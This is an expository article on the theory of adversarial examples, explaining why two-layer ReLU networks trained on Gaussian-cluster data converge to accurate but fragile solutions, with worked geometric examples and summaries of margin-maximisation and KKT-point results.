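# How feature learning on Gaussian-mixture data makes two-layer networks vulnerable to adversarial examples

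## What are the network, the data and the attack?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. For example, a classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel an altered copy that looks identical to a person. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) credit Szegedy and colleagues (2014) with observing that deep neural networks are extremely vulnerable to such changes, and add that the reasons remain unclear.

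One possible explanation for adversarial examples is that standard training finds a fragile network even when a robust one exists for the same task. Nobody can yet prove or refute this for a large image classifier, so theorists study a much simpler case, in which a network with one hidden layer is trained on data from well-separated Gaussian clusters. They can prove that the trained network classifies new points almost perfectly but can still be fooled by a small change to the input.

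### The network and its training

The input x is a list of d numbers. The network computes

f(x) = Σ a_j ReLU(w_j·x + b_j),

where the sum runs over the hidden neurons and ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Neuron j has a weight vector w_j with d entries, a bias b_j and an output weight a_j. The weight vector is a direction in the input space, and the neuron is active when the input reaches far enough in that direction. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class, +1 or −1, so neurons with a positive a_j count towards class +1 and neurons with a negative a_j towards class −1. Frei and colleagues train all of these numbers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, simplify a little: they fix half of the output weights at one positive value and half at its negative, and train only the w_j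 and b_j.

Training uses n examples x_i with known classes y_i. The product q = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as f(x) moves further from zero on the correct side. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)), is a penalty that falls as q rises, from about 5 at q = −5 to 0.69 at q = 0 and 0.007 at q = 5. The training loss is the average penalty over the n examples. It never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the weights long after the network classifies every training point correctly.

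Gradient descent lowers the loss L in small steps. Each step replaces θ, the vector of all trainable numbers, with θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, a smooth path that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Frei and colleagues use gradient flow, which is easier to analyse, while Li and colleagues follow gradient descent itself for a finite number of steps.

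Gradient flow and gradient descent can differ in a way that matters for robustness. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies about the smallest case possible, with two neurons and two training points at −1 and +1 on a line. Once both points are classified correctly, gradient flow moves the boundary between the classes towards the midpoint, where it is most robust. Gradient descent also moves the boundary towards the midpoint, but from almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln(t) after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. A true theorem about where gradient flow ends can therefore describe a network that gradient descent would take too long to reach in practice.

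### The data

The data come from a Gaussian mixture with k clusters, whose centres are the vectors μ_1, …, μ_k. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes. A data point is x = μ_j + ξ, where j is a cluster chosen uniformly at random and ξ is Gaussian noise with d independent coordinates, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The label y is the class of cluster j.

The cluster j shapes the data, but the training set contains only x and y, so Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, treat j as a latent variable. Sorting photographs into "animal" and "vehicle" produces data of roughly this kind. Horses and frogs may form quite separate groups, but both are labeled "animal".

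Every centre has length √d, and the centres are orthogonal (at right angles, so that their inner products are zero) or nearly so. Li and colleagues take them exactly orthogonal with σ = 1. They also require the two classes to have comparable numbers of clusters. Frei and colleagues allow any σ up to 1 and some overlap between centres, provided that

k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10,

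where p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different centres. In words, there must not be too many clusters, and they must not point in similar directions. If the centres are random points on a sphere of radius √d and σ = 1, the condition permits up to about √d clusters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Exactly orthogonal centres with much smaller noise, σ = 1/√d, permit up to about d.

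Those logarithmic factors are large enough in practice that, with orthogonal centres and σ = 1, the inequality cannot hold for even two clusters until d reaches about 1.4 million. The theorem of Frei and colleagues therefore applies only in very high dimensions, and experiments are needed to test whether the same thing happens at ordinary sizes. The synthetic experiment of Li and colleagues uses k = 10 and d = 3,072, the number of values in a 32-by-32 colour image. The numerical examples below use the same d and k, with σ = 1 and exactly orthogonal centres.

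Min and Vidal use the same model at a different scale, with centres of length 1 and noise of variance α²/d in each coordinate. Multiplying everything by √d gives the version used here, with σ = α.

### Why large noise does little harm

With σ = 1, the noise is about as long as the centre itself. Its squared length is the sum of the squares of d normal variables. Each square averages 1, so the squared length averages d and the length is about √d. The length hardly varies from one draw to the next. *Concentration of the squared norm of a high dimensional sub-gaussian vector* (Spokoiny, 2023) gives a bound from earlier work by Laurent and Massart. The squared length exceeds d + 2√(dt) + 2t with probability at most e^(−t), and falls below d − 2√(dt) with probability at most e^(−t). For d = 3,072, √d is 55.4, and setting t = 7 shows that the length is between 52.7 and 58.1 with probability at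 least 99.8%.

Along any one fixed direction, though, the noise is small. The noise is Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, so its component along a given unit vector is normal with standard deviation σ. With σ = 1, that component is typically about 1 in size and exceeds 3 in about 3 draws out of 1,000. The squared length is still roughly 3,072 because it sums the squared components along 3,072 perpendicular directions, each of which contributes about 1. The appendix of *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* gives the bounds used in the proofs. The length exceeds σ√(2d) with probability at most e^(−d/16), and the component along a fixed direction exceeds σ ln d in size with probability at most 2d^(−ln(d)/2).

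A few fixed directions, those of the centres, separate the clusters. If a data point x comes from cluster i, its inner product with the centre μ_i is d plus noise with standard deviation √d, so 3,072 give or take 55. If x comes from any other cluster, the inner product is 0 give or take 55. A rule that assigns x to the centre with the larger inner product would confuse two given clusters only if the noise in the difference between the two inner products were 39 standard deviations from its mean, which for practical purposes never happens.

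A learner does not have the cluster centres, but it can use the training points in their place. The inner product of two training points is 3,072 give or take 96 if they come from the same cluster, and 0 give or take 96 if they come from different clusters. The inputs therefore clearly show the cluster structure, even though the labels omit it.

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (GMM stands for Gaussian mixture model), picture a pair of clusters as two parallel sheets, each of d − 1 dimensions and perpendicular to the line between the two centres. The sheets are √(2d), or 78, apart. The points of each cluster stray only about 1 from their sheet but spread widely within it, so the clusters are not tight balls.

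The data are therefore easy to classify well. Frei and colleagues show that a linear classifier is enough. Its weight vector is the sum of the class +1 centres minus the sum of the class −1 centres, and the sign of the inner product of x with this vector is almost always the correct class.

### How to measure accuracy and robustness

Clean accuracy is the probability that the sign of f(x) equals y for a fresh data point (x, y). Robust accuracy at radius δ is the probability that the sign of f(x + ρ) equals y for every perturbation ρ of Euclidean length at most δ. Under this definition, the attacker can choose ρ after seeing the network and the data point. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at δ = 0 and cannot increase as δ grows.

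The robust radius is the largest δ that a classifier withstands on nearly all points. Li and colleagues define "nearly all" to mean that the share of points where the classifier fails shrinks to zero as d grows. Frei and colleagues require the predicted class to stay the same rather than to be correct, but the difference is negligible for a classifier that is almost always right on clean data. Both papers measure the radius on new points and give its rate of growth in d without determining constant factors. Smorodinsky and colleagues instead use the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, which is stricter because a single badly placed point determines it, but weaker because it doesn't cover new data.

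Euclidean length can be a misleading measure of how visible a change is. A perturbation of length 10, spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates, moves each coordinate by 0.18, while the noise already in the data moves each by about 1.

### Why √d is the yardstick

Two orthogonal cluster centres of length √d are √(2d) apart. Adding μ_j − μ_i to a point from cluster i turns it into a typical point of cluster j, so if the two clusters belong to opposite classes, no accurate classifier can be robust to perturbations of length √(2d).

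Half of that distance is enough. If clusters i and j belong to opposite classes, the attack can shift the points of cluster i by (μ_j − μ_i)/2 and those of cluster j by the same amount in the opposite direction. Both groups then have the same distribution, centred on the midpoint between μ_i and μ_j. Any classifier gives one answer at each location, so it misclassifies about half of the combined group. Min and Vidal prove more generally that at radius √(d/2), about 0.71√d, every classifier misclassifies at least a fraction min(k₊, k₋)/k of the points, where k₊ and k₋ are the numbers of clusters in the two classes. With five clusters in each class, that fraction is one half, and for d = 3,072 the radius is about 39.

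This is why results in this area compare robust radii with √d. A classifier whose robust radius is a fixed fraction of √d is as robust as the geometry allows, up to a constant factor. The trained networks have a robust radius at most of order √(d/k), which is well short of that, and the gap widens as the number of clusters k grows.

The clusters are deliberately placed far apart so that a robust classifier can exist. If points of opposite classes lay close together, a small perturbation could carry one onto the other, and no classifier could be robust. Min and Vidal cite several earlier proofs that no robust classifier exists for certain distributions, and researchers have proved that for some other tasks robustness must reduce accuracy. On the clustered data, however, Min and Vidal show that the classifier with the highest possible clean accuracy, which in effect picks the nearest centre,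 is also very nearly the most robust one. Robust two-layer ReLU networks also exist for this data. Frei and colleagues give this as their reason for using clustered data, since it lets them study why training produces a fragile network when robust ones exist.

### Implicit bias and feature learning

A network with many neurons can usually fit its training data in many ways, and the loss function has no term for robustness. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to favor one kind of solution among those that fit. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the idea in its most familiar way, to explain why networks do well on new data even without a term in the loss to encourage this. Most research has treated the bias as a benefit, but the work on Gaussian clusters studies a case where the same bias that gives high clean accuracy also gives a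 small robust radius.

The bias favours different solutions depending on how far the weights move during training. In the kernel regime, also known as the lazy regime, they barely move from their random starting values. The network then behaves like a linear model on fixed random features, and training only changes how it combines them. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) associates this regime with networks that have far more parameters than necessary and large initial weights.

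In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, the first layer's weight vectors turn towards directions in the data. Small initial weights favour this regime, though *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that for very wide networks the learning rate and width also matter. Li and colleagues start their synthetic experiment with weights of standard deviation 0.00001, so almost everything in the final weight vectors comes from the data. Their theorem and that of Frei and colleagues both concern this regime, and the fragility they prove results from the directions the neurons learn.

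## Can any two-layer network classify this data robustly?

A two-layer ReLU network with one neuron per cluster classifies the Gaussian clusters almost perfectly, and no perturbation shorter than a fixed fraction of √d changes its answer. A network with one neuron per class, built from the same cluster centres, is just as accurate on clean data, but a perturbation of length about √(d/k) can change its answer. Both networks' weights are set by a formula rather than by training, so their robustness depends only on geometry and doesn't determine which network gradient descent finds. The calculations below assume that the centres are exactly orthogonal unless otherwise stated.

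### One neuron per cluster

The robust construction comes from *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. It has k neurons. Neuron j has the weight vector 4μ_j/d, the bias −2 and an output weight y_j, which is +1 or −1 according to the class of cluster j. This decoupled network computes

f_dec(x) = Σ y_j ReLU(4μ_j·x/d − 2).

A point x from cluster i has an inner product of about d with μ_i, so neuron i receives about 4 − 2 = 2 and is active. Its inner product with every other centre is about 0, so every other neuron receives about −2 and outputs zero. The network's output is therefore about +2 or −2, with the correct sign. Noise hardly matters, because for d = 3,072 and σ = 1 the value that each neuron receives has a standard deviation of only 0.07.

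Because only neuron i is active, the output near x depends on the input only through μ_i·x. A change perpendicular to μ_i has no effect until it is large enough to activate another neuron.

Each weight vector has length 4/√d, so a perturbation of length δ changes the value a neuron receives by at most 4δ/√d. To allow for noise and some overlap between the centres, the proof by Frei and colleagues assumes only that neuron i receives at least 1 and the others at most −1, which is true of nearly all points once d is large. A perturbation of length √d/8 changes each value by at most 1/2, so neuron i still receives at least 1/2, the others still receive at most −1/2, and the predicted class stays the same.

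The true robust radius is larger than √d/8. Li and colleagues use the same network multiplied by d/4, so that the weights are μ_j and the biases −d/2, and prove a radius of √d/3 for exactly orthogonal centres. For an input exactly at the centre μ_i, no step shorter than √d/2 can change the predicted class. Neuron i switches off when μ_i·x falls from d to d/2, and the shortest step that does this has length √d/2 and points straight towards the origin. Switching on any other neuron requires a step at least as long, because its inner product must rise from 0 to d/2.

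Whether a perturbation of length exactly √d/2 changes the class depends on how an output of zero is classified. At the point μ_i/2 every neuron is off and the output is zero, which Frei and colleagues count as class −1. An input of class +1 therefore changes class there. An input of class −1 must be moved further, until a neuron of class +1 outweighs the neuron of its own class. The shortest perturbation that does this has length √(d/2), which is half the distance between two centres.

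The biases are as important as the directions of the weights. Suppose that the network kept its weight vectors but had no biases, so that it computed Σ y_j ReLU(μ_j·x). At a centre of class +1, the neurons of all the other clusters would then be exactly at the point where they switch on. An attacker could lower μ_i·x a little and raise the inner products with all k₋ centres of class −1 a little, and every one of these changes would lower the output immediately. A perturbation of length √(d/(k₋ + 1)) would be enough. With a bias of −2, small rises have no effect, because each inner product has to reach d/2 before its neuron does anything. (Min and Vidal get a similar effect without biases, by using a different activation function.)

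### One neuron per class

The averaged network needs just two neurons. Write S₊ for the sum of the class +1 centres and S₋ for the sum of the class −1 centres. The network is

f_avg(x) = ReLU(S₊·x) − ReLU(S₋·x).

A sum points in the same direction as an average, so each weight vector points along the average of the centres of its class. A trained network has many more than two neurons, but Min and Vidal point out that any number of neurons can compute the same function, as long as each points along one of the two averages and their contributions add up to the right total.

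This network is accurate. For a point from a cluster of class +1, S₊·x is d plus noise with standard deviation σ√(k₊d), while S₋·x is only noise, with standard deviation σ√(k₋d). With d = 3,072, five clusters in each class and σ = 1, S₊·x has mean 3,072 and S₋·x has mean 0, each with a standard deviation of about 124. Their difference has a standard deviation of 175, so the network misclassifies the point only if noise lowers the difference by about 17.5 standard deviations. Min and Vidal bound the probability of a mistake by 4 exp(−Cd/(4σ²k)), where C is a constant.

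To attack it, lower S₊·x and raise S₋·x at the same time. The vector S₊ − S₋ is a sum of k orthogonal vectors of length √d, some with a minus sign, so its length is √(kd). A step of length t in the opposite direction is

ρ = −t(S₊ − S₋)/√(kd).

Start from a centre of class +1, where S₊·x = d and S₋·x = 0. The step lowers S₊·x by t·k₊√(d/k) and raises S₋·x by t·k₋√(d/k). Since k₊ + k₋ = k, the output becomes

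d − t·k₊√(d/k) − t·k₋√(d/k) = d − t√(kd),

which reaches zero at t = √(d/k). (The class +1 neuron is still active at that point, so the formula holds all the way.) An input of class −1 needs the same step with the opposite sign. The attacker thus needs only one perturbation for the whole data set, up to sign. It is a universal perturbation.

The attack can be so short because the effects of small changes to the input add up faster than their lengths. The step moves the input by only √d/k along each of the k centre directions, and each of these moves lowers the output by the same amount. Together, the k moves lower the output k times as much as one move, but they are at right angles, so by Pythagoras the whole step is only √k times as long. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the same mechanism for the individual coordinates of an input,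 where each coordinate has a small effect but the total can exceed the margin by which the classifier was correct.

This also explains why the network can tolerate noise of length 55 but fail against an attack of length 17.5. The noise has a component of only about 1 along S₊ − S₋, while the attack lies entirely in that direction. Because σ = 1, the distance of 17.5 to the boundary is also 17.5 standard deviations.

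Min and Vidal prove that an attacker can find essentially no better direction. Let a and b be the components of a perturbation along S₊ and S₋. The perturbation can lower the output by at most √(k₊d)·|a| + √(k₋d)·|b|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(kd) times the perturbation's length. At a centre, the output has to fall by d, so the length must be at least √(d/k).

With noise, nearly all points withstand every attack of length (1 − ε)√(d/k), but an attack of length (1 + ε)√(d/k) succeeds on nearly all of them. Min and Vidal call the radius √(d/k), which is 1/√k in their units, "critical". The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially in ε²d/(kσ²), so the change from failure to success happens within a few multiples of σ. In the example with d = 3,072 and k = 10, nearly all points withstand every perturbation of length 14, and the universal perturbation succeeds on nearly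 all of them at length 21.

Biases protect the decoupled network, but Li and colleagues show that they cannot protect the averaged one. With any two biases that keep the averaged network accurate on clean data, its robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k) is close to zero. A neuron that serves a whole class has to be active on every cluster in that class, and while it is active it responds to all of their centres, because a bias cannot switch off only some of those directions.

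### A worked example

Suppose d = 10,000, so each centre has length 100, and there are 16 clusters, eight in each class. The input is the centre of a cluster in class +1.

The averaged network's output there is 10,000. The attack moves the input by 6.25 along each of the 16 centre directions, away from the eight centres of class +1 and towards the eight of class −1. Each move lowers the output by 6.25 × 100 = 625, so all 16 together lower it by 16 × 625 = 10,000, to zero. The whole perturbation has length 6.25 × √16 = 25.

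On the decoupled network the same perturbation has little effect. The active neuron's input falls from 2 to 1.75, and the inputs to the class −1 neurons rise from −2 to −1.75, so those neurons stay off. Bringing the output to zero in this direction would take a step of length 200. The best attack on the decoupled network moves directly against μ_i, without using the other clusters, and still needs a length of at least 50.

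The table gives the lengths for this example and for k = 100 with 50 clusters in each class.

| | Formula | k = 16 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged network | √(d/k) | 25 | 10 |
| Decoupled weights without biases | √(d/(k₋ + 1)) | 33.3 | 14.0 |
| Decoupled network | √d/2 | 50 | 50 |
| Half the distance between opposite centres | √(d/2) | 70.7 | 70.7 |

These figures show the geometry and are not a simulation. There is no noise in them and no training.

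The averaged network is less robust than the decoupled network only when there are more than four clusters. With one cluster in each class (k = 2), it withstands perturbations up to √(d/2), which is as good as any classifier can do. For d = 10,000, both networks have a radius of 50 at k = 4, and the averaged network's radius shrinks as k grows further. The proved bounds are less sharp. Frei and colleagues guarantee the decoupled network a radius of √d/8, or 12.5 for the same d, which exceeds the averaged network's radius only when there are more than 64 clusters. Their result is about how the radii grow, which does not depend on the constant 1/8.

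### Why a flat boundary is fragile

To show that the data are easy to classify, Frei and colleagues use a linear classifier with weight vector S₊ − S₋. Under their conditions on the clusters, it classifies a new point correctly with probability at least 1 − 2d^(1 − ln(d)/2), and its output has magnitude about d.

The classifier is exactly as fragile as the averaged network. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a linear classifier's robust radius at a point is its normalised margin, which is the size of the output divided by the length of the weight vector. Here that is d/√(kd) = √(d/k) again.

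Where both neurons of the averaged network are active, its output is S₊·x − S₋·x, the same as the linear classifier's. Where only one neuron is active, the network and the linear classifier agree on the class. They can differ only where both neurons are off, and the attack does not enter that region. So the averaged network has, for practical purposes, a flat boundary despite its two ReLUs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch of five clusters, in which the averaged network's boundary is a straight line close to the data, while the decoupled network's boundary bends around the clusters and stays farther away.

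A different linear classifier would not help if the classes have equal numbers of clusters. In the example with d = 10,000 and k = 16, any two centres of opposite classes are 141 apart. But each class has eight orthogonal centres of length 100, whose average has length only 35.4, so the averages of the two classes are just 50 apart. If all the centres of a class lie on the same side of a flat boundary and at least a distance r from it, then so does their average. A boundary that separates the classes has the two averages on opposite sides, so r can be at most 25, and the boundary must come within 25 of at least one centre.

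To do better, a network needs a boundary that bends. ReLU neurons allow this, but only if different neurons are active for different inputs, as in the decoupled network.

### A comparison with nearest neighbours

The 1-nearest-neighbour rule gives a new point the class of the closest training point. Frei and colleagues compare it with trained networks for σ = 1/√d, where the noise has length about 1. For d = 10,000, two points from the same cluster are between 1 and 2 apart, and points from different clusters are about 141 apart. The rule is therefore almost always correct as long as the training set has a point from every cluster. To change its answer, an attacker has to move the input about halfway to another cluster, a distance of roughly 70.

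The smaller noise barely improves the averaged network's robustness. Its critical radius is √(d/k) for any σ that the theory allows, so with k = 100 it still fails at a radius of about 10.

With σ = 1 the clusters are much wider, but the nearest-neighbour rule remains robust. The squared distance from a new point to a training point is about 2d within a cluster and about 4d between clusters. The new point is therefore about √d/2 from the boundary between a training point in its own cluster and one in another cluster, or 50 for d = 10,000. Since this simple rule is robust using only the training points and their labels, high dimension alone does not explain why the averaged network is fragile on the same data.

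### Why clean accuracy does not reveal the difference

For d = 3,072, k = 10 and σ = 1, the averaged network makes a mistake only if the noise in one direction is about 17.5 standard deviations from its mean. The decoupled network makes one only if the noise along some centre exceeds about 27.7 standard deviations. Both probabilities are below 10^(−60). Both networks would therefore score 100% on any test set that anyone could collect, so comparing their clean accuracy would not show that the averaged network fails at a perturbation length of 17.5 while the decoupled network withstands almost 28.

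The training loss does not distinguish the two networks either. Multiplying a network's output by a positive constant leaves its predictions and robust radius unchanged, but if the network classifies every training point correctly, a larger constant brings the logistic loss closer to zero. Both networks can therefore reach a training loss arbitrarily close to zero. If gradient descent ends up near one rather than the other, it must be because of its implicit bias.

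## Why does maximising the margin lead to a fragile network?

If gradient flow runs for long enough, it approaches a network that, roughly, gets every training point right by a fixed amount while keeping its weights small. Theorists call this maximising the margin. In a linear classifier, maximising the margin also maximises robustness, whereas a two-layer ReLU network trained this way on clustered data ends up accurate but fragile.

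### Where gradient flow ends

Multiplying all the parameters of a two-layer network by a positive number α multiplies its output by α². A network whose output scales with a fixed power of α is called "homogeneous". The predicted class therefore depends on the direction of θ, the vector of all parameters, but not on its length.

The main theorem applies once the average logistic loss on the n training points falls below ln(2)/n. A single misclassified point would contribute at least that much, so by then the network classifies every training point correctly. From then on, the loss tends to zero, the length of θ tends to infinity, and the direction of θ converges to that of a KKT point of the problem

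minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training point.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved this for every direction that the weights keep coming back to, but did not show that the direction converges. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, showed that it does by proving that the path traced by θ/‖θ‖ has finite length. The theorem holds for any width and any starting point, but it does not guarantee that the loss will fall below the threshold.

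The margin of a network is the smallest value of y_i f(x_i) over the training set. Scaling up the weights increases the margin without changing any prediction, so to compare networks fairly we divide the margin by ‖θ‖². If θ is scaled so that the margin is exactly 1, this normalised margin is 1/‖θ‖². The network with the smallest weights in the problem above therefore has the largest normalised margin.

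Gradient flow favours a large margin because the logistic loss falls roughly like e^(−q) when q = y f(x) is large. Suppose one training point has q = 5 and another has q = 10. The first has a loss about 150 times as large, so it has more than 99% of the two points' combined influence on the weights. As the weights grow, this imbalance becomes more extreme, and training in effect depends only on the points with the smallest q. Lyu and Li proved that a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases once the loss has passed the threshold.

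### What a KKT point is

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are first-order conditions for an optimum of a constrained problem. Roughly, at a KKT point, no small change to the weights would reduce their norm without pushing some training point below the required output of 1. Such a point is always the best solution overall for a linear classifier, as *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes, but for a ReLU network it may not be the best overall, or even the best among nearby networks.

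The conditions for a two-layer network include two equations for each neuron j:

w_j = a_j Σ λ_i y_i s_ij x_i

b_j = a_j Σ λ_i y_i s_ij

Both sums run over the training points. The coefficient s_ij is 1 if neuron j is active on x_i, 0 if it is inactive, and can take any value from 0 to 1 if the neuron is exactly at its activation threshold. The multiplier λ_i is nonnegative, and it is zero unless x_i lies on the margin, where y_i f(x_i) = 1.

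So each weight vector is a weighted sum of training points. For a neuron that counts towards class +1, the sum adds points of class +1 and subtracts points of class −1. The gradient of f(x_i) with respect to w_j is a_j s_ij x_i, so training only adds multiples of training points to w_j. The random starting weights remain, but they become negligible as the sum grows.

The decoupled network, the robust one with a neuron for each cluster, cannot be a KKT point because it violates the equation for the biases. Each of its neurons is active only on points of its own class, so a_j y_i is positive for every point that contributes to b_j. The equation therefore requires positive biases, but the decoupled network's biases are −2. A neuron can have a negative bias at a KKT point only if points of the opposite class contribute to that bias.

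### Margin in weight space and distance in input space

If the smallest absolute output of a linear classifier w·x on the training points is 1, its boundary is 1/‖w‖ from the nearest point. Among such classifiers, the one with the smallest ‖w‖ therefore has the boundary farthest from the training points.

In a two-layer network, ‖θ‖² includes every weight and bias, even those of neurons that are inactive everywhere near x_i. The distance from x_i to the boundary depends only on how the output changes around x_i. ‖θ‖² still gives a lower bound on this distance, but not an upper bound. A perturbation of length δ changes the input to neuron j by at most ‖w_j‖δ, so it changes the output by at most δ Σ |a_j|‖w_j‖, which is at most ½δ‖θ‖². If the output at x_i has the correct sign and absolute value at least 1, the boundary is therefore at least 2/‖θ‖² away.

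Maximising the margin raises this guaranteed distance but not necessarily the true distance, which can be much larger. A network with large weights may have a small guaranteed distance and still be very robust.

Lyu and Li noted a lower bound of this kind and suggested that longer training might make networks more robust. In their experiments, image classifiers became noticeably more robust with longer training, on both training and test images. A network can still be fragile at the end of training, because it can become more robust and remain far less robust than the best possible network.

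### An example with orthogonal inputs

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates the difference with d training points x_i = √d·e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Half the points belong to each class. Each point is like a cluster without noise, and there are as many clusters as dimensions.

Their robust network is the decoupled network at half the scale. Neuron j has weight vector 2x_j/d, bias −1 and output weight y_j. At x_i, neuron i has pre-activation 1 and every other neuron has pre-activation −1. The robust radius is again √d/2.

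Suppose we remove the biases and halve the weight vectors to x_j/d. Neuron i still receives 1 at x_i, so the outputs on the training points don't change. The weights are smaller, so the normalised margin is larger. But the other neurons now receive exactly 0 at x_i, which puts x_i on the edge of all their active regions.

To attack a point of class +1, add

z = (4/d) × (the sum of the training points of class −1).

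Each of the d/2 neurons of class −1 then receives 4/d, so together they lower the output by 2, from 1 to −1. The length of z is 2√2, or about 2.8, for every d. By comparison, the network with biases withstands perturbations of length up to 50 when d = 10,000.

### Why averaging gives a larger margin still

The averaged network, with one neuron per class, has a larger margin than either of these. Suppose again that d = 10,000 and there are 16 clusters, eight in each class, with exactly orthogonal centres and no noise. We scale each network so that its output at every centre is +1 or −1. Multiplying a neuron's output weight by a positive number and dividing its weight vector and bias by the same number does not change the function, so we can also choose the number for each neuron that makes ‖θ‖² smallest.

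| | ‖θ‖² | Guaranteed distance, 2/‖θ‖² | True distance at a class +1 centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged network | 0.11 | 17.7 | 25 |
| Decoupled weights without biases | 0.32 | 6.25 | 33.3 |
| Decoupled network | 32 | 0.06 | 50 |

The network with the smallest weights is the least robust, and the network with the largest weights is the most robust.

By Pythagoras's theorem, the sum of eight perpendicular centres is only √8 times as long as one centre, so a single neuron that covers eight clusters by averaging their centres needs much less weight than eight separate neurons. The attack on the averaged network is short for the same reason.

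Biases add much more to ‖θ‖² than weights do for the same effect on a neuron, because the inputs are long. A bias of size 1 changes the value that a neuron receives by 1. A weight vector of length only 0.01 can do the same, because it multiplies an input of length 100. The biases that make the decoupled network robust account for nearly all of its ‖θ‖².

The comparison is suggestive, but it does not establish which solution training reaches. Gradient flow can converge to a KKT point that does not have the smallest weights, so a proof has to cover every KKT point.

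### A proof for nearly orthogonal training points

Vardi and colleagues gave such a proof for training points that are themselves nearly orthogonal. Their theorem assumes that all n points have length √d, that each class has at least a share c of them, and that

n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)),

where p is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different training points. Then for every KKT point, whatever the width of the network, one vector z fools the network on the whole training set. Subtracting z from any point of class +1 brings the output down to −1 or lower, and adding z to any point of class −1 raises it to at least 1. The vector z is a multiple of Σ y_i x_i, the sum of the class +1 points minus the sum of the class −1 points, and its length is at most of order √(d/(c²n)).

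The proof has three steps, told here for an attack on a point x_i of class +1.

1. Every training point lies exactly on the margin. Suppose that one did not. Its λ would be zero, so its own term would be missing from all the weight vectors, and its output would have to come from the other training points. Those have small inner products with it, so at least one of them would need a very large coefficient. But a coefficient that large would push that other point's own output above 1, which would make its λ zero as well, a contradiction.

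2. Subtracting z does not raise the value that any neuron of class +1 receives. The weight vector of such a neuron is a sum of terms y_q x_q with non-negative coefficients. Each of these terms has an inner product of at least d − np with Σ y_l x_l, and the limit on n makes this number positive.

3. Subtracting z raises the total output of the class −1 neurons by at least 2. Some of them may be off at x_i, where a small increase would have no effect. However, the KKT equations keep them from being far below the point where they switch on. A first, short part of z brings all of them at least to that point, and the rest of z then increases their outputs. They must respond strongly enough in total, because otherwise the network could not give the training points of class −1 an output of −1.

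The robust networks escape the argument at the third step, because their biases hold the neurons of the other class far below zero.

For n exactly orthogonal training points and classes of equal size, the bounds in the proof give a perturbation slightly longer than 4√(d/n). This is shorter than √d/2 only if n is more than about 64. If n is proportional to d, the length stays bounded as d grows. With about √d/ln d random points on the sphere, it grows roughly like d^(1/4), much more slowly than √d.

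Nothing in the formula for z depends on the network, so the same perturbation works on every network to which gradient flow might converge. (Whether attacks on real networks carry over in this way is a separate, empirical question.)

The theorem's main weakness is its limit on n, which requires fewer training points than dimensions and excludes clusters, because points in the same cluster have large inner products. Vardi and colleagues also give a version for training sets of any size that requires only the points on the margin to be few and nearly orthogonal. But Frei and colleagues point out that it is not clear in advance when these points will meet that condition.

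### Experiments with larger training sets

Vardi and colleagues tested whether the limit on n matters in practice. They drew random points from the sphere of radius √d, gave each a random label, and trained two-layer networks of width 1,000. The dimension d ranged from 100 to 1,000, and the number of training points was d^0.5, d^0.8, d, d^1.2 or d^1.5. For d = 1,000, the largest training set had nearly 32,000 points, whereas the theorem's condition, taken literally, allows only a handful.

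After training, they counted a point as on the margin if its output was within 10% of the smallest. They moved all the points on the margin along the single direction Σ y_i x_i, summed over those points, and recorded the shortest step that changed the predicted class of every one. In every setting, this step was much shorter than √d. With d^0.5 training points, all of them were on the margin, and with the larger training sets at least 92% were, so one short perturbation changed the network's prediction on nearly the whole training set.

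In a separate test with n = d, the length of the perturbation hardly changed as the width varied from 100 to 8,000. Wider networks have more than enough neurons for a robust solution, so their fragility does not come from a lack of capacity.

The experiments support the view that the limit on n comes from the method of proof. But the labels were random, so the networks could learn nothing that would generalise to new points, and the results apply only to training points.

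### How long convergence takes

Vardi and colleagues used a very unusual training procedure in these experiments, raising the learning rate by a factor of 1.1 every 100 steps and stopping only when the loss was below 10^(−30). They did this because the theorem describes the limit of infinite training time, and at a constant learning rate the network approaches that limit extremely slowly.

Lyu and Li worked out that, for a two-layer network, the loss after time t falls like 1/(t ln t) and the length of θ grows only like √(ln t). Doubling the length requires raising the training time to the fourth power. When they trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the normalised margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate. With a learning rate that increased as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012.

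A network trained for a normal length of time may therefore be quite far from any KKT point. In the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, for instance, the boundary starts in the best possible place when training begins from the usual random weights and zero biases. Gradient descent first moves it away and only later brings it slowly back.

Lyu and Li proved that, within a finite time, training passes through approximate KKT points, which meet the conditions up to a small error. The fragility theorems assume exact KKT points, so they do not automatically cover approximate ones. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by analysing gradient descent directly for a finite number of steps, but their analysis requires very small initial weights and exactly orthogonal centres.

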